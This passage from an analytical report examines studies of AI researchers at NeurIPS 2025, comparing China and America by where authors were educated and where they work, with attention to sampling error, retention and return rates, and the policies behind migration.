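The authors were not independent, because The Economist included everyone on each paper and co-authors tend to come from the same country. If six people on a paper all studied in China, the sixth adds little information. Statisticians allow for this with a *design effect*, which is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of authors per paper and *ρ* measures how similar co-authors' origins are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. The Economist did not publish *ρ*. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.5 and 6.7 authors per paper,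 the design effect is about 3.8. Multiplying the margin of error by the square root of the design effect raises it to about 3 points.

A *ρ* of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. About 94% of authors working in China are of Chinese origin, compared with 35% in America and, by subtraction, about 16% elsewhere. If each paper's authors all worked in one country but were otherwise a random mix, these differences would produce a *ρ* of about 0.45. International papers would lower the value, and a tendency of Chinese researchers abroad to work together would raise it. Even with a *ρ* of 1, the margin would be only about 4 points.

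China's share by origin was therefore probably between 48% and 54%. Carnegie China repeated the study with more than 10,000 authors and found 57%, so chance in The Economist's sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The 2019 baseline is less precise because it includes only 675 authors. Its 29% figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points if the authors were sampled independently, and perhaps twice that if MacroPolo also sampled whole papers. The 22-point increase since then has a combined margin of 5 to 7 points, so it cannot be due to sampling error alone. The four-point increase since 2022 could be, because its margin would be at least four points if the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2019 one.

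China's five-point lead as a place of work is also close to the smallest the sample can detect. The margin of error is about 2.6 points if authors are treated as independent and about 5 with the design effect. It might be larger still, since co-authors are more likely to share a workplace than an origin. A tie between China and America is just about possible on the sample alone. The complete count of first authors is stronger evidence that China came out ahead at this conference.

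The return rate rose, but it is hard to say exactly by how much. About 180 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample were of Chinese origin, and perhaps 115 of them had gone abroad for graduate study, so a return rate of 12% would represent about 14 people. In the 2018 study, MacroPolo could follow only 14 authors who had finished graduate school in America and moved on. Three of them (21%) worked for Chinese institutions, and MacroPolo put the margin of error at 22 points. The true increase in the return rate between 2019 and 2025 could be anywhere from about 8 to about 24 points.

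### People whom the researchers could not trace

Random sampling does not correct for authors who leave no record of their education. MacroPolo acknowledged in its 2018 study that it had excluded certain authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions for this reason. If The Economist's AI tools found education records for more of these authors in 2025 than MacroPolo had found by hand, some of the growth in China's share would come from better searching.

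The 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed made up 56% of the Chinese-origin authors in the 2019 sample, so the sample must have contained about 179 such authors. If these were 29% of the authors whose first degree MacroPolo knew, then MacroPolo knew the first degree of about 616 of the 675 authors and was missing about 60.

Even if all 60 had studied in China, the Chinese share in 2019 would have been about 35%, and it would have risen by 16 points by 2025 instead of 22. The effect on retention would be smaller, because only about 74 authors of any origin worked at Chinese institutions in 2019, and about 66 of them were already known to be of Chinese origin. China's retention rate in that sample can therefore hardly have been above 40%, far below the 68% of 2025.

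### Who publishes at NeurIPS and who does not

The more serious objection is that NeurIPS authors may not represent the best AI researchers in each country. MacroPolo warned in 2019 that NeurIPS was only one conference, particularly important for deep learning, and that other conferences, citations and machine-learning contests should supplement it. The Economist gave more specific caveats about Chinese promotion rules and American companies that publish little.

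A researcher in Beijing with a promotion at stake may submit work that an equally able researcher in California would post online or never write up. China had 19% more first authors than America. If researchers in China were 19% more likely than equally able researchers in America to have a first-author paper at the conference, that would account for the whole lead. A difference in incentives could plausibly have an effect of that size.

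Promotion rules are a much weaker explanation for the growth in the share of Chinese-origin authors. If the pool of researchers hadn't changed, people of Chinese origin would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to appear in the sample, relative to everyone else, for their share to rise from 29% to 51% in six years. More than half of the Chinese-origin authors in 2019 worked at American institutions, where Chinese promotion rules don't apply.

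Companies also differ in how much they reveal. Most leading Chinese developers release their models openly, which already discloses much of what a paper would, and papers help them attract staff and users. The American companies with the most advanced models generally sell access to them and keep their methods secret. A researcher at Alibaba is therefore more likely to appear in the sample than someone doing similar work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

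This secrecy has increased, so it affects the trend as well as the level. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method. If American companies held back about 340 papers that they would have published under their earlier habits, publishing those papers would have brought America level with China in first authors. Nobody knows how many they held back. American companies still publish at the conference, and Google is among the top affiliations, but 340 papers is only about 6% of the total.

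The Economist's sample also overstates China's retention rate because it misses Chinese-origin researchers at American laboratories that do not publish. Out of every 100 Chinese-origin authors in the sample, about 68 worked in China, 22 in America and 10 elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that another ten of similar ability worked at these laboratories. The retention rate would then be 68 out of 110, or 62%. The return rate would also fall, since many of these researchers took graduate degrees in America and stayed.

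The finding that Chinese-origin researchers are as common in America as American-origin ones could be wrong in either direction. It is based on people in America who publish, many of them at universities. Staff at secretive companies may have different backgrounds, and The Economist found a lower share with Chinese degrees among GPT-5's contributors.

Promotion rules, open publication by Chinese companies and secrecy at American ones all make China look stronger as a place of work. Together they could easily explain a five-point lead, but they could not plausibly explain the whole change since 2019, when authors in America outnumbered those in China by more than five to one.

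### Errors from using the first degree as origin

The definition of origin, by contrast, mostly understates China's share, because people who grew up in China but went to college in America count as American. In its 2018 study, MacroPolo corrected some of these cases by using the location of a person's high school where it could find one. The later studies describe origin only in terms of undergraduate degrees. Foreign students who took first degrees in China are wrongly counted as Chinese, but there are probably far fewer of them among NeurIPS authors.

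The error in the overall shares is likely to be small. If one in ten authors with American first degrees had grown up in China (a made-up proportion), China's share would rise from 51% to about 52% and America's would fall from 12% to about 11%. China's retention rate would drop by up to two percentage points, because most of these authors presumably stayed in America.

The comparison within America is more sensitive to how authors are classified. Roughly 35% of authors working there had Chinese first degrees, and about the same share had American ones. If one in ten of those with American first degrees were counted as coming from China instead, the shares would be about 38% from China and 32% from the United States. The Economist's figures are therefore sound evidence of where researchers were educated, but they probably understate how many of those working in America grew up in China.

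## Carnegie China's larger study of the same conference

In The Economist's sample, China led America as a place of work by 37% to 32%, which is about the smallest gap detectable with 600 papers. The third edition of the tracker, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on 23 September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors at the same conference. They found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States, so the lead held in the larger sample. The Carnegie Endowment compares the results with those for 2022. Some of the study's figures differ from The Economist's by as much as six points, and its migration figures are easy to misread.

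### How Ma and Yang chose and classified the authors

For the earlier editions, researchers drew authors at random and then searched for each one's education. Ma and Yang started with all 25,677 authors on the 5,823 accepted papers. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that they took career histories from OpenReview, where authors fill in their own profiles, partly so that the conference can avoid sending papers to the authors' colleagues for review. Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to help process the profiles, and people checked the results.

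The final sample has 10,280 people, 40% of the total. They are the authors for whom Ma and Yang could establish both undergraduate and graduate education, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), an article in a Korean-language newspaper in the United States.

Each self-reported profile belongs to one person, so there is little risk of confusing researchers who share a name, as can happen in a web search, and crediting one Wei Zhang with another's doctorate. It is still hard to tell which country employees of multinational companies work in, because an entry that names only Microsoft does not show whether the person works in Beijing or near Seattle.

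The change in how people entered the sample matters at least as much as the sample's larger size, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as the main difference from the previous edition. With 10,280 people, chance would move a share by only about one percentage point. But 15,397 authors are missing, probably not at random. Conference organisers need to know about an author's recent colleagues, so a professor has little reason to list a first degree from 1995, while a doctoral student may have only two or three entries to make. The sample therefore probably leans towards younger people, which would favour China. It may also leave out company researchers who never went to graduate school.

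China leads America by 660 people in the sample. The two countries would be level if America led by the same number among the missing authors, a gap of about 4.3 percentage points that could easily go unnoticed. The main evidence against such a gap is The Economist's count of first authors, which does not depend on anyone's profile. The Economist counted 19% more first authors in China than in America, the same margin as for all authors in Ma and Yang's sample.

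### The changes since 2022

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the proportion of authors working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the proportion working in America fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. It also reports that, over the same period, the proportion who were of Chinese origin rose from 46.3% to 57.4%, the proportion who were of American origin fell from 19.8% to 13.3%, and China's retention rate rose from 56.6% to 68.7%.

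These figures show two main causes of China's growth as a place of work. The larger number of people starting out in China would have added about 6 percentage points to the country's share of authors if the retention rate had stayed at its 2022 level. The higher retention rate added about 7 more. People who came to China after a first degree elsewhere added almost nothing.

The Carnegie Endowment calls the series a continuous longitudinal study, a term that in social science usually means following the same people over time. The tracker instead takes a new set of authors from each conference, so the rise in retention could come entirely from younger authors who had not published at NeurIPS before.

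The ranking of institutions also changed. In 2022 Google came first, and Microsoft and Meta were in the top ten. In 2025 Peking University was first and Tsinghua second, followed by KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university. Google had dropped to seventh and was the only company left in the top ten. The number of Chinese universities in the top ten had risen from two to five. The ranking uses authors' current affiliations, so it counts students and staff at KAIST but not graduates who work elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless describes KAIST as third in producing talent.

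Google's fall may partly result from the method. Google ranked second, after Tsinghua, in the count by Praas and colleagues. Counting affiliations on papers favours institutions whose staff appear on many papers, while Ma and Yang seem to count each person once. Company researchers may also be less likely than students to have a complete OpenReview profile. If so, Ma and Yang's sample undercounts researchers at companies, and most of the companies at this level are American.

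### How the largest employer can have a net loss

China employs more of the researchers than any other country, yet Ma and Yang report a net loss of 1,729 for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. A table of researchers' origin against place of work shows how both findings can be true. Some of its numbers come directly from the totals that 헤럴드경제 미주판 published, and the approximate ones are calculated from rounded percentages.

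| Country of first degree | Works in China | Works in the United States | Works elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,056 | about 1,250 | about 600 | 5,903 |
| United States | about 40 | 1,214 | about 115 | 1,369 |
| Elsewhere | about 80 | about 1,050 | about 1,880 | 3,008 |
| Total | 4,174 | 3,514 | 2,592 | 10,280 |

China educated 5,903 of these people as undergraduates, and 1,847 of them now work abroad. Only 118 people with first degrees from other countries work in China, so it has a net loss of 1,729. But the 4,056 who stayed outnumber everyone in the study who works in the United States. The United States lost 155 of its own graduates and gained 2,300 people from elsewhere, who make up about two-thirds of those working there.

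The net balance is the number of people working in a country minus the number who took a first degree there. A country that educates many future researchers can therefore have a large net loss even if most of them stay. South Korea is another example. The Carnegie Endowment credits it with notable gains, and its retention rate of 77% is higher than China's, but it has about 100 fewer authors working there than it educated.

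The balances also reflect moves accumulated over several years, although the Carnegie Endowment writes that America saw its net gain "in 2025". The figure of 2,145 is therefore not comparable with Stanford HAI's net gain of about 310 people, which covers one year. It is also not the total for the conference, since the sample includes only 40% of authors.

China's net loss fell from 19% of all authors in the 2022 sample to 17% in the later one, and America's net gain fell from 27% to 21%. As a share of the people China educated, its net loss fell more, from 41% to 29%.

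Retention is a better measure of whether a country keeps its graduates because it does not depend on how many there are. America's rate of 89% is the highest that Ma and Yang report, and Europe's 60% is below China's 69%. If China kept its graduates at America's rate, it would have about 1,180 more people in the sample. However, doctoral students abroad count as lost even if they plan to return, and those in Beijing count as retained even if they then take a job in California.

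### The ratio of 30 to 1

The Carnegie Endowment's ratio of 30 to 1 compares two numbers in the table, the roughly 1,250 people in America with Chinese first degrees and the roughly 40 people in China with American first degrees. Several news reports described it as a ratio of people who had moved in each direction. The Straits Times wrote in *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) that one person "made the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. The Indian news agency IANS described one researcher making "the reverse move" in *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026).

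The ratio leaves out returnees, so it counts far fewer people than have moved from America to China. The Economist's figures imply that up to 11% of Chinese-origin authors earned a graduate degree abroad and returned, which would be about 650 people in Ma and Yang's sample. Even if only half of them studied in America, they would outnumber the 40 people with American first degrees by about eight to one. Some of those 40 may also have grown up in China and gone to college in America.

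Much of the ratio also reflects the size of the two groups. Authors of Chinese origin outnumber those of American origin by 4.3 to 1, so there would be more Chinese-origin authors in America than American-origin authors in China even if both groups were equally likely to move. About 21% of the Chinese-origin authors work in America and about 3% of the American-origin ones work in China, so a Chinese-origin author is still about seven times as likely to work in the other country.

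The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment concludes that the imbalance has shrunk. But the 2022 figure is very uncertain because it depends on very few people. That year's sample contained 1,460 people of Chinese origin, of whom 31.8%, or about 464, worked in America, so only about ten people of American origin worked in China. If the sample had happened to include six of them, the ratio would have been 77 to 1, and with 16 it would have been 29 to 1. The fall from 46 to 30 could therefore be due to chance. The fall in the share of Chinese-origin authors who work in America, from 32% to 21%, is more reliable because it is based on hundreds of people in each year.

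### Two sets of figures for 2022

Ma and Yang's figures for 2022 differ from the ones that MacroPolo published and Sheehan and Zhuang later used. The table below compares both versions with the two analyses of 2025. The 58% retention rate in the first column comes from The Economist, and the approximate figures in the last row are calculated from the other results.

| Measure | 2022, earlier accounts | 2022, Ma and Yang | 2025, The Economist | 2025, Ma and Yang |
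|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin | 47% | 46.3% | 51% | 57.4% |
| American origin | 18% | 19.8% | 12% | 13.3% |
| Working in China | 28% | 27.1% | 37% | 40.6% |
| Working in America | 42% | 46.4% | 32% | 34.2% |
| China's retention rate | 58% | 56.6% | 68% | 68.7% |
| Chinese-origin share of authors in America | 38% | about 32% | about 35% | about 36% |

The two sets of 2022 figures are within two points of each other for China, but they differ by more than four on America's share as a place of work. If people with incomplete histories were spread evenly across countries, leaving them out would raise every country's share in proportion. China's share is slightly lower, so leaving them out would not explain the difference alone. Ma and Yang must have included different people or classified some of them differently.

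Ma and Yang probably rebuilt the 2022 figures instead of copying the published ones, and South Korea's share is further evidence of this. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives MacroPolo's 2022 result for researchers from South Korea as 2%, while Ma and Yang have 4.8%. Their 2022 sample had about 3,150 people, since 1,460 were 46.3% of it, so a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they also built the 2022 figures from OpenReview profiles, their comparison of 2022 with 2025 would be fairer than one that combines results from two methods.

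One of the study's main conclusions depends on this choice. Ma and Yang report that the share of America-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four points, and take this as evidence that the United States is still a magnet for Chinese talent. Their figures imply that the share rose from about 32% to 36%. But MacroPolo had put the 2022 share at 38%, as KrASIA reported, and compared with that figure the share fell by two points. There is good evidence that America still relies heavily on people educated in China, but only poor evidence on whether this reliance has grown since 2022.

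This share is also easy to confuse with the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in America, which fell by about 11 points. IANS reported that "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States" had increased, which could mean either. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reported that the number of such researchers had risen by four percentage points. Their number almost certainly rose by much more than 4%, because their share of all authors fell only from about 15% to 12% while the number of papers the conference accepted more than doubled from the 2,671 that MacroPolo counted.

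Estimates of how fast the Chinese-origin share of researchers is still growing also depend on the figures used. Between 2022 and 2025, the share rose by four percentage points if MacroPolo's 2022 figure is compared with The Economist's for 2025, and by 11 points in Ma and Yang's series. By the first measure, most of the growth was over by 2022, while by the second, growth slowed only moderately.

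### Why the two analyses of 2025 differ

The Economist's comparison of China with America closely matches Ma and Yang's. Both samples have a little over four authors of Chinese origin for every one of American origin. The Economist's sample has 16% more authors working in China than in America, and Ma and Yang's has 19% more. The two analyses' retention rates are within a percentage point of each other.

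The two studies differ mainly in the share of authors from, or working, outside China and America. In The Economist's figures, 37% of authors came from other countries or had origins the newspaper could not establish, and 31% worked in other countries. In Ma and Yang's sample, the shares are 29% and 25%. This smaller remainder makes both China's and America's shares larger, so all four of the main percentages are higher in the Carnegie study.

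One possible reason is that authors in other countries are less likely to have complete profiles. The first-author count supports this. About 32% of accepted papers had a first author who was outside China and America or whose location The Economist did not determine. That is close to the 31% in The Economist's sample and well above Ma and Yang's 25%. First authors may be distributed differently from other authors, but a seven-point difference would be surprising.

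Reweighting Ma and Yang's sample to match The Economist's distribution of workplaces lowers the Chinese-origin share from 57.4% to about 54.5%. That drop accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two studies. The remaining gap of 3.5 points is only slightly larger than The Economist's likely margin of error.

The other likely reason is how each study treated people of unknown origin. Ma and Yang left them out, but The Economist may have kept them in its total, which would lower every country's share. MacroPolo's 2019 sample appears to have lacked the first degree of about 9% of authors. If The Economist had a similar gap, China's 51% would become 56% of authors with a known origin, and America's 12% would become 13%. Both figures would then be within about a percentage point of Ma and Yang's. This explanation is weaker for place of work, because papers almost always list an affiliation.

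Unlike Ma and Yang's sample, The Economist's also gives extra weight to professors who sign many papers. Ma and Yang's sample may also exclude older professors because their profiles are incomplete. If older researchers are less likely to have studied in China, as the rapid growth of Chinese AI suggests, both differences would make Ma and Yang's Chinese share higher than The Economist's. The best estimate for the whole conference is probably between the two, at around 54% or 55%.

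Hong Kong probably explains little of the difference. 헤럴드경제 미주판's list of leading places of work includes Singapore, with 2.6% of authors, but not Hong Kong. Hong Kong's universities publish a lot of AI research, so Ma and Yang most likely counted Hong Kong as part of China, as The Economist may also have done.

### What a second study of NeurIPS can confirm

The two studies have different weaknesses in how they traced people. The Economist looked up a random sample of authors and could have confused people with the same name, while Ma and Yang used self-reported histories and left out most authors. These separate problems are unlikely to have produced the same retention rate and almost the same ratio between China and America by coincidence. China's lead among authors at NeurIPS 2025 is therefore well established, though its exact size remains uncertain.

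Repeating the analysis with more authors does not test whether those authors represent the field. Both studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin, and both miss researchers whose employers do not let them publish. China's lead in Ma and Yang's sample is equivalent to about 1,650 people when scaled up to the whole conference. If American laboratories had that many more unpublished researchers of similar ability than Chinese laboratories, the lead would disappear, and no sample of NeurIPS authors could show this.

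China's lead is much larger among everyone who publishes regularly on AI than among authors at the most selective conference. The newer Digital Science totals quoted by 凤凰网 are 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, or 3.6 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 at NeurIPS. The lead might be smaller still, or become an American one, among researchers who wrote the very best papers, but Ma and Yang's headline results do not separate them from the rest.

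## Who stays, who returns and why

The share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from about a third in 2019 to about two-thirds in 2025. The conference studies can't show how much of this rise came from people moving, because each study samples a new set of authors. Many of the authors in the 2025 samples were still undergraduates or at school in 2019. To find out whether researchers are leaving America, a study would have to check where the same people work years later.

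### Following the same 100 people

In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in MacroPolo's sample from the 2019 conference who had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

If the 100 were a random sample of all such authors at the 2019 conference, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 79% to 92% for the proportion who stayed and about 5% to 17% for the proportion who went to China. Ten of the 100 went to China over six years, or about 1.7% a year.

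Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and 6 are finishing doctorates or hold temporary research posts. More than half of the company employees work for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Many of the 87 have moved from a university to a company since 2019. Some of them have probably stopped publishing as a result, so a new conference sample would miss them even though they never left America.

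Five of the ten who went to China became professors at leading universities, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and two founded companies. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, he was lead author of widely cited papers, some with the best-known researchers in the field. He returned in 2023, and Moonshot has since raised more than a billion dollars. Some American start-ups now build their products on its Kimi models, which they find good and cheap.

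Yang counts as one departure, like anyone else, so a small outflow could still matter a great deal. But the follow-up is too small to show that America loses its most enterprising people. Three of the 87 who stayed also founded companies. If founders were no more likely to leave than anyone else, at least two of the five would end up among the ten in China by chance about one time in 12.

The follow-up records researchers' employers, and an employer's home country is not always where the researcher works. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has offices in San Jose and Seattle, as KrASIA notes, and Microsoft has a laboratory in Beijing. A researcher can join a Chinese company without leaving America, or return to China and work for an American one. A few such cases among the 100 would change the result by only a few percentage points.

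### How most can stay while the return rate doubles

The Economist found that the return rate rose from 12% to 28% over the same six years. This is compatible with 87% of an older group staying in America, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that of 150 older researchers of Chinese origin, 36 went to graduate school in China and 114 in America. In 2019, 100 of the 114 work in America and 14 have returned to China. By 2025, those 100 have stayed or left in the same proportions as the people in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up. A younger group of 330 has also started to publish by then. Of these, 100 went to graduate school in America, and 36 of those 100 have already returned to China.

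| | Older group, 2019 | Older group, 2025 | Younger group, 2025 | Both groups, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate school in China, still there | 36 | 36 | 230 | 266 |
| Graduate school in America, still there | 100 | 87 | 64 | 151 |
| Graduate school in America, now in China | 14 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Graduate school in America, now elsewhere | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 330 | 480 |
| Return rate | 12% | 21% | 36% | 28% |
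| Retention rate | 33% | 40% | 81% | 68% |

The ten departures raise the older group's return rate from 12% to 21% because few of its members had returned before. The younger group's higher rate brings the overall rate to 28%.

The ten departures from America have much less effect on China's overall retention rate, which would be 66% instead of 68% if all ten had stayed there. Nearly all of the increase in retention comes from the 230 younger people who never left China. The number of Chinese-origin researchers in America still grows from 100 to 151, although fewer people from the younger group went there, and they made up a much smaller share of their group.

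The best-supported finding is that more people never leave China, which is based on The Economist's sample of almost 4,000 authors. The evidence that established researchers mostly stayed in America is more direct, but it comes from only 100 people.

It is less clear how much more often recent graduates go home, because the size of the rise in the return rate is uncertain and the rate combines researchers who returned long ago with those who returned last year. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia, whose report KrASIA republished, that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in America and 30% return to China. This is close to The Economist's figure, but it is one student's impression. Looking up the 2022 conference's Chinese-origin authors again would be a better test.

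Evidence on newcomers is also indirect. Sheehan and Zhuang thought a larger share of talented Chinese researchers were choosing not to come to America at all, but called their data on this limited. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026). Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that international applications to American doctoral programmes for 2026–27 fell by 21% and student visas by 23%. All these figures cover every subject, and the last two cover every nationality. These figures and the drop in America's net inflow in the AI Index make a fall in the number of Chinese AI students likely, but none of them measures it.

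### Stay rates and returnees in other sciences

Chinese scientists in other fields have also become somewhat less likely to stay in America. According to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, more than nine in ten of those who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. For more recent graduates the figure had fallen to about 83% by 2023. Both rates are within the margin of error of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87%, so AI researchers could be either more or less likely to stay than other scientists. The groups also differ, because the 2019 authors included established professors, who have more to give up by moving than new graduates do.

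The Stanford brief summarises a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, who used more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals, mainly in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. They inferred from names which authors were ethnically Chinese, and counted a person as a returnee when the affiliation on their papers changed from a foreign institution to one in China. The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half came from America.

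Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) used these figures as evidence of a growing exodus. The increase is probably large, but the comparison with 2004 exaggerates it. The data begin in 2003, so Ru and colleagues could recognise a returnee in 2004 only if that person had published abroad in one of these journals the year before. The total also depends on how many Chinese scientists were abroad, so it does not show how likely each was to leave.

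To test whether the better scientists were the ones returning, Ru and colleagues compared the more-cited half of Chinese scientists in America with the less-cited half. Between 2003 and 2022, the more-cited half became about three percentage points more likely to return relative to the other half. Chemistry accounted for almost all of this change. *Where China Stands in the Global Race for Talent* (2024), by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, had concluded that more Chinese students were returning but that the top talent was not. For most fields, the two findings are compatible.

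The returnees' later work varied just as much by field. Chemists did better than similarly qualified colleagues who stayed in America, while life scientists did worse. Physicists did slightly better than Chinese colleagues who stayed, but worse than non-Chinese ones. These results give little basis for guessing how AI researchers fare after they return.

Returnees may also help the people around them. Scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors saw their citation-based scores rise by about 8% in the year they first wrote a paper with a returnee, and by about 15% after three years. Among scientists who had never worked with a returnee, one additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17%. This figure is harder to interpret because a university with new money can hire returnees and equip its existing staff at the same time. If AI is similar, the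 ten people who went to China would contribute more than their own papers.

### The reasons people give

The Economist interviewed early-career researchers from China who had recently moved back from America or had gone back and forth. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. They said the job market, interesting work and being close to family outweighed these drawbacks. The Economist did not report how many people it interviewed. It also spoke only to people who had moved, and those who stayed in America may have weighed these factors differently.

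Nikkei Asia talked to Chinese students at NeurIPS 2025 who were still deciding whether to return to China. One was unsure what President Trump would do about visas. Another, at Princeton, was considering a job at ByteDance because frontier AI work was now possible in China. The student had also heard a rumour that Microsoft's staff in Beijing could not use the same cloud services as those in America, which would make a Chinese employer the better choice. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had recruiting booths at the conference. Sheehan told Nikkei that five or ten years earlier, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to America. That has changed for reasons other than American policy, and a friendlier policy would not reverse it.

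Accounts of pay differ. *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing headhunters offer Chinese-born engineers at Meta, Google and OpenAI the same pay as in Silicon Valley without the headaches of working there. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times as large as those in China. Both accounts can be true if Chinese companies match American pay only for the few people they want most. Lee thought that many Chinese employees also leave because racism and stereotypes block their promotion in America. She added that those who return have to accept bureaucracy and political constraints on academic work, and that some lose foreign collaborators.

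For some people, the attractions of China cannot be separated from the problems in America. Song-Chun Zhu, an AI professor, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* attributes his move to generous funding for a new institute there, and also to the neglect of his ideas in America and suspicion about his identity.

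Press coverage of well-known returnees can make returning look more common than it is. Times Higher Education counted more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who left American posts for China in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Carnegie China's sample includes about 1,250 Chinese-origin authors working in America. At the pace of Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, around 20 of them would leave for China each year, and more than 97% would stay. Many of the published cases also come from outside AI. The latest example in Times Higher Education is a semiconductor specialist, and Kim's *Coming Home* begins with an engineer from Apple's chip team. Examples of researchers who stayed abroad are just as easy to find. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* contrasts Yang with the mathematicians Hong Wang and Yu Deng, who won Fields Medals in 2026.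 Both started their education in China and built their careers in America and Europe.

The scientific publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries (*Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time*, 2025). Among those in China, 13% would consider moving abroad in the next two or three years, down from 35% in 2022. In the United States, the share rose from 24% to 40%.

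The press release doesn't give the number of respondents in each country. But even if each survey had only 200 respondents per country, the margin of error for these changes would be eight or nine points, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Funding seems to be one reason for the changes. About half of those considering a move mentioned it, and only 9% of researchers in America expected funding in their field to increase soon, compared with 44% in China.

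The survey covers all fields, and far more people consider moving than move. Researchers who want to leave America would not necessarily choose China. Among everyone considering a move, the most popular destinations were Canada, Germany and the United States. The answers from China are more relevant to AI because they fit the conference results, where the main change is that more people stay where they are.

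### Chinese recruitment programmes

The Qiming Plan, a Chinese government programme to attract researchers from abroad, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. It grew out of the Thousand Talents Plan of 2008, which had a branch for scientists under 40. PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Ambition* reports that China renamed the programme in 2021, after FBI investigations, and has since run it more secretly. It adds that signing bonuses have reportedly reached 3 to 5 million yuan, and that an extra round in summer 2025 was only for people in America and Europe.

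A salary of $100,000 is closer to American university pay than to pay at a leading AI company, so it alone would tempt few company researchers. The grants may matter more to a young academic. Huxiu says recruits to the Young Thousand Talents programme returned because they could have their own laboratory, team and budget sooner.

According to PostQuantum, a 2023 study in *Science* found that the programme's recruits went on to publish 27% more papers than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad, and 144% more as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. The programme gave them laboratories to head, which may largely explain the second result. Neither result shows how many would have returned without the money. Qiming's secrecy makes it difficult even to count its AI recruits. The programme may well have contributed to the higher return rate, but returnees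 account for only a small part of the rise in retention.

Chinese policy can also prevent people from leaving. In 2026, China barred the two co-founders of the AI start-up Manus from going abroad while regulators examined the company's $2 billion sale to Meta, according to *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions*. Such restrictions came too late to affect the 2025 conference, but they could make future retention rates a less reliable measure of what researchers want.

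### American visas, funding and university places

Authors had submitted their papers for NeurIPS 2025 by the middle of that year, so later American policies cannot explain the conference results. The restrictions most likely to have influenced these authors date from 2018 to 2023, because many of them had chosen a graduate school several years before submitting.

In those years, Chinese students faced new visa restrictions, long delays in renewing visas and talk of a complete ban. The American government investigated many researchers of Chinese descent, and prosecutors brought a series of prominent cases, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. The pandemic then closed both countries' borders, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights between them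 was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic.

The Carnegie Endowment says more Chinese researchers are probably staying at home because of US visa restrictions and plentiful jobs in China's AI industry. It cites a 2020 proclamation that suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the United States linked to the Chinese military. The timing is consistent with an effect from the proclamation, but the pandemic and rapid growth in Chinese AI occurred in the same years. Comparing graduates of those institutions with graduates of other Chinese universities would help separate the proclamation's effect from these other factors.

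The best-known recent measure is a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main work permit for skilled foreigners. President Trump announced it on 19 September 2025, the day after NeurIPS told authors which papers it had accepted, so it cannot have affected either study of that conference. Guidance issued a month later exempted people already in America who switched from another visa, such as a student visa, so the fee mainly hindered hiring from abroad. Huxiu also describes a newer $100,000 charge on foreign graduates who want to stay and work for one to three years under Optional Practical Training. If America applies it as described, it would affect the recent graduates whom the H-1B exemption protected.

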